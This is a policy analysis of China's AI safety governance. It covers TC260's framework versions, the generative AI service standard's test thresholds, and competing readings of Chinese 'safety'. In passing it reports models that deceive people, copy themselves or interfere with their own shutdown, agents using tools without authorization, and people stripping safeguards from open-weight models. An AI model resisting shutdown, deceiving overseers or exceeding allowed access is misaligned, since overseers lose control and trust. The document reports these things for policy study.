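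Version 3.0 is more specific than 2.0 about the risks of open-weight models. It says people can remove, weaken or bypass a model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. TC260 also criticizes closed models, because outsiders can't easily check safeguards that the developer alone designs. According to a state television interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), 3.0 also lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. This goes beyond the single sentence in 2.0, but the framework is voluntary, so the prohibitions are unlikely to stop criminals.

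Two officials from the organizations that drafted version 3.0 of the framework discussed testing in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of evaluation: companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology center said there was still an urgent need to develop regular professional testing of safeguards, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. His remark suggests that third-party verification and regulators' spot checks were still largely a plan.

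Despite its warnings, version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". The same sentence makes preventing risks the starting point and goal of governance, and calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risks. Version 1.0 also put innovation first, but its list of principles did not mention catastrophic risks. It came out four months before DeepSeek released R1, so the "first priority" phrase is not a sign that R1 changed the government's priorities.

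### Is the framework meant for foreign or Chinese readers?

If the framework is mainly a diplomatic document, its warnings about extreme risks may be meant to impress foreign governments. If it is written mainly for Chinese officials and engineers, it is more likely to reflect what they believe and to shape later rules.

There is some evidence for the first view. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and has published every version in both Chinese and English. Oxford Analytica's *China seeks to shape global AI safety* interpreted the first version as a sign of Beijing's global ambitions. State media promoted the second version abroad, for example in Lin's (2025) *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an English-language article in Science and Technology Daily. All three versions also call for international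 cooperation.

Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge version 2.0 to be mainly domestic, for three reasons. Its contents are most useful to Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The CAC released it at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different, vaguer initiative on AI cooperation. Finally, version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards, including those on labeling.

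The last reason is weaker than it looks. Version 1.0 called for rules on explicit and implicit labels, but the CAC published its draft labeling measures the same month, so the framework is very unlikely to have caused them. It probably announced what the regulator had already decided to do. This still supports the domestic reading, because advance notice of the regulator's plans helps the companies that will have to comply.

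Version 3.0 gives more support to the view that the framework is meant mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 again released it during Cybersecurity Week, and its nine pages on managing agents are more useful to engineers than to diplomats. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expected Chinese regulators to use 3.0 as a benchmark when supervising companies.

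The language is useful in diplomacy too. Later that September, Xi said on a visit to Washington that AI must stay under human control, which is also how the fifth principle of 3.0 ends. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in the same month China's foreign ministry dismissed an American AI executive's proposal to slow frontier AI development as "fearmongering". TC260 wants Chinese developers to manage extreme risks while continuing to build more capable systems, and foreign governments should not read its warnings as an offer to slow down.

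## Do binding requirements cover frontier risks or mainly content?

China's binding rules for AI companies deal mostly with content, data and user protection. Companies can legally ignore the framework's warnings about weapons and loss of control unless regulators turn them into requirements, and by early December 2026 regulators had done very little of this. No published Chinese rule appears to require tests for frontier risks or to make a model's release depend on the results.

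| Document | Date | Legal force | Does it name frontier risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 technical document on generative AI | February 2024 | Guided the assessments that companies file with regulators | Yes, in one sentence |
| Draft standards system | January 2025 | None; a plan for future standards | Yes, including loss of control |
| Security standard for generative AI services | April 2025 | Recommended, but needed in practice to register a service | No |
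| Emergency-response guide | September 2025 | Guidance | Only a brief mention of cyberattacks |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | October 2025 | Law, but without new duties for developers | No |
| Draft standard on grading AI applications | July 2026 | None while it is a draft | Not as a separate category |
| Safety benchmark | July 2026 | None; a testing platform in preparation | Not among its announced dimensions |

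### The test a chatbot has to pass

A test of dangerous capabilities would naturally belong in the security standard for generative AI services, because companies submit material based on that standard when they register a chatbot. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It applies to services for the public, so it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

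The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. An appendix of reference methods suggests how many test questions a company should write for each.

| Category | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
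| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must hold at least 2,000, and the company must update it monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions for people to check and at least 1,000 for software to check. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A second test covers refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It must also answer at least 95% of a sample of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics.

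None of the standard's 31 risks is about weapons, cyberattacks, deception by the model or loss of control. The nearest are the promotion of terrorism and threats to national security. A company could include questions about weapons under these headings or among the 870 questions that the minimums leave unassigned, but the standard does not require it to.

Even then, the test result would reveal little about frontier risks. A model can give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but a single usable recipe for a nerve agent could lead to disaster. The test also covers only a model's answers to questions, so it can't show whether an agent would break into another system or disable its own shutdown script.

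### How the long-term risks dropped out

An earlier version did mention frontier risks. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024, told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks. It called for caution toward AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and for attention to AI that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons.

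In May 2024, the authorities turned the document into a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, which omitted the reference. The final version did not restore it, as AI Safety in China also noted.

This change did not remove any test for companies, since the sentence set no method, threshold or duty to report. But companies used the document for registration, and later drafters could have built on the sentence. Four months after the draft, TC260 listed much the same dangers in version 1.0 of the framework, which is voluntary. Chinese standards writers were clearly still aware of these risks, but had moved them out of a document with practical force.

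### Plans, emergencies and grades

TC260's draft standards system of January 2025 lists 24 existing and future standards for putting the framework into practice. According to Concordia AI, it includes standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, some already approved, and planned standards on loss of control, alignment and agent safety. One proposed guide would explain how to build safeguards against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was working on it.

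The more practical emergency-response guide of 22 September 2025 covers harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. The newsletter AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level. The guide mentions AI that shares hacking techniques, but not weapons or loss of control. The newsletter argues that the guide's response teams, drills and reporting channels could later be used for catastrophic risks. This is plausible for a sudden cyberattack, but less so for a model that hides its behavior, because the company would first have to notice the problem.

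The Cybersecurity Law amendment of 28 October 2025 has the highest legal rank of these documents but the least effect on developers. Its new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the government will do to promote cybersecurity, and it creates no obligations for companies.

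The framework's grading scheme came closer to becoming a standard on 15 July 2026, when TC260 published a draft for classifying and grading AI applications, described in China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). Companies would classify an application by its setting, its task and the system's capability and autonomy. They would then grade it by the probability and severity of harm, on the framework's five-level scale.

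Under the draft, the strictest applicable level sets the overall grade, so a highly capable system would no longer get a middling grade just because it has few users. But the draft grades applications, so a powerful model that a company is still testing may get no grade. The appendix sorts risks into cyber systems, information, the physical world, ethics, and "cognition and derivative risks". Loss of control could fit in the last group, since TC260 calls it a derivative risk in the framework.

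The benchmark reported that month is closer to the older content rules. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research center under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies to help build it. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The security standard, which the center helped draft, also covers 31 risks in five categories, so the two lists are probably the same.

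### Two readings of Chinese "safety"

Concordia AI and the Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Singer see real and growing official attention to frontier risks. The China Media Project thinks Western researchers have mistaken a system of political control for a shared concern about safety.

Concordia AI's best evidence is the draft standards system, which it reads as a sign that a leading standards body intends to address frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer add that China is likely to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. In line with that forecast, TC260 published its map of standards only four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and the grading draft appeared ten months after version 2.0. But more than a year after they wrote, the guidance on weapons and loss of control has not become binding.

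*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes how the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks. Both organizations then tested Chinese and foreign models for these risks, and the laboratory used British government software in its tests. Concordia AI therefore helped produce some of the evidence for its own view, and Singer co-wrote both this essay and the Carnegie article.

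Elmgren and colleagues conclude that China treats frontier safety as secondary to AI development and economic growth. They note that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere, had no dedicated staff or budget. None of the Chinese companies that signed an international safety pledge in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled it.

The China Media Project bases its case on the standard that companies must meet. It studied the sample test questions and also asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI praised the government's work and named no programs. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also promoted government initiatives. This very small trial shows that political controls shape the models' answers, but not how much the companies do about other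 dangers.

The project also connects censorship to catastrophic risk. Some lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. If they are right to include it, a model that follows China's content rules more closely is in one respect more dangerous.

Sheehan and Singer concede much of this. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, but they say officials have since added other concerns. The China Media Project supports talks between scientists on catastrophic risks. The two sides disagree mostly about how much weight to give nonbinding documents.

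The China Media Project is closer to the truth about the rules now in force, although "political control" is too narrow. Only a handful of the 31 risks are plainly political, and many of the others, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would worry regulators anywhere. Sheehan and Singer have the better evidence about the direction of official thinking, because a wish to censor chatbots would not explain why TC260 writes about models that copy themselves or resist shutdown.

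### How official experts rank the risks

A November 2025 report helps explain why the warnings have produced so few requirements. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It ranked chatbot data leaks in certain industries as a medium priority. Loss of control ranked medium to low despite its very high severity, according to AI Safety in China.

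This method favors problems that already exist. It will rank a danger from future systems low until those systems are nearly here, when regulators may have little time left to prepare. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A new ranking might also differ, because ten months after CAICT's ranking, TC260 reported in version 3.0 of the framework that some current models had already interfered with their own shutdown.

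CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This observation from inside the Chinese system supports the China Media Project's reading.

The same think tank does test for one frontier risk, which is that models will write attack code for non-experts. It rated two of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) as high risk and nine as medium. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The security standard has no test aimed at this risk.

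### What the timing can and cannot show

The draft labeling measures, version 1.0 of the framework, and the draft security standard all appeared in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. People who doubt that R1 made Beijing abandon safety often cite the labeling measures and version 2.0 of the framework, but officials may have completed all three projects simply because they had already started them.

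The government could have shelved these projects to help its companies, just as the cabinet dropped the AI law from its 2025 plan. It continued them instead, which counts against the claim that R1 caused a sharp turn away from regulation. This continuity is poor evidence for the stronger claim that Beijing considered R1 and chose to prioritize safety.

After R1, TC260 added a principle on loss of control and new warnings about open-weight models to the voluntary framework. But one of the two standards that accompany the security standard, on data annotation (labeling examples to train a model), became less demanding. The draft had required 30% of the annotations to be about safety. The final version of April 2025 cut this to 3%, though it added a minimum of 200 examples per risk. DeepSeek had by then joined the drafters of the main security standard. It is unknown whether R1 influenced the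 cut.

### The steps of 2026

Decisions from 2026 are better evidence of a fresh choice because officials had at least a year of experience with R1 when they made them. AI Safety in China reported that in early September the CAC, which enforces the content rules, publicly drew attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology. The security standard leaves out risks of this kind.

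Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned of both political and technical dangers. In an essay published that month, he described six main risks of AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reported his warning that hostile use of AI could expose weaknesses in critical systems. He wanted a comprehensive risk control system set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a system could strengthen frontier safety, political control or both.

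In May, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarizes a 90-page report that TC260 published on AI agents. Most of the 11 threats in the report are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but it also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene.

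The new binding rules address areas other than frontier risks. The regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors, which is a social protection. In October China introduced export controls on AI, but AI Safety in China concluded that these would not end the release of open-weight models.

Beijing may already influence AI releases informally. Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, writes that Beijing is willing to slow them. Schaefer links this willingness to a long contest over whose AI the developing world will use, so safety may not be the main motive.

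Existing rules place few requirements on open-weight models. In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and experts from Alibaba and DeepSeek explained that Chinese regulation exempts research and the open release of models. They recommended more caution with frontier models, because people could misuse open versions to cause extreme harm. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who co-wrote the article, has separately argued that the State Council needs explicit legal power to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose such dangers. In October 2026, experts were still circulating drafts of an AI law that could grant that power.
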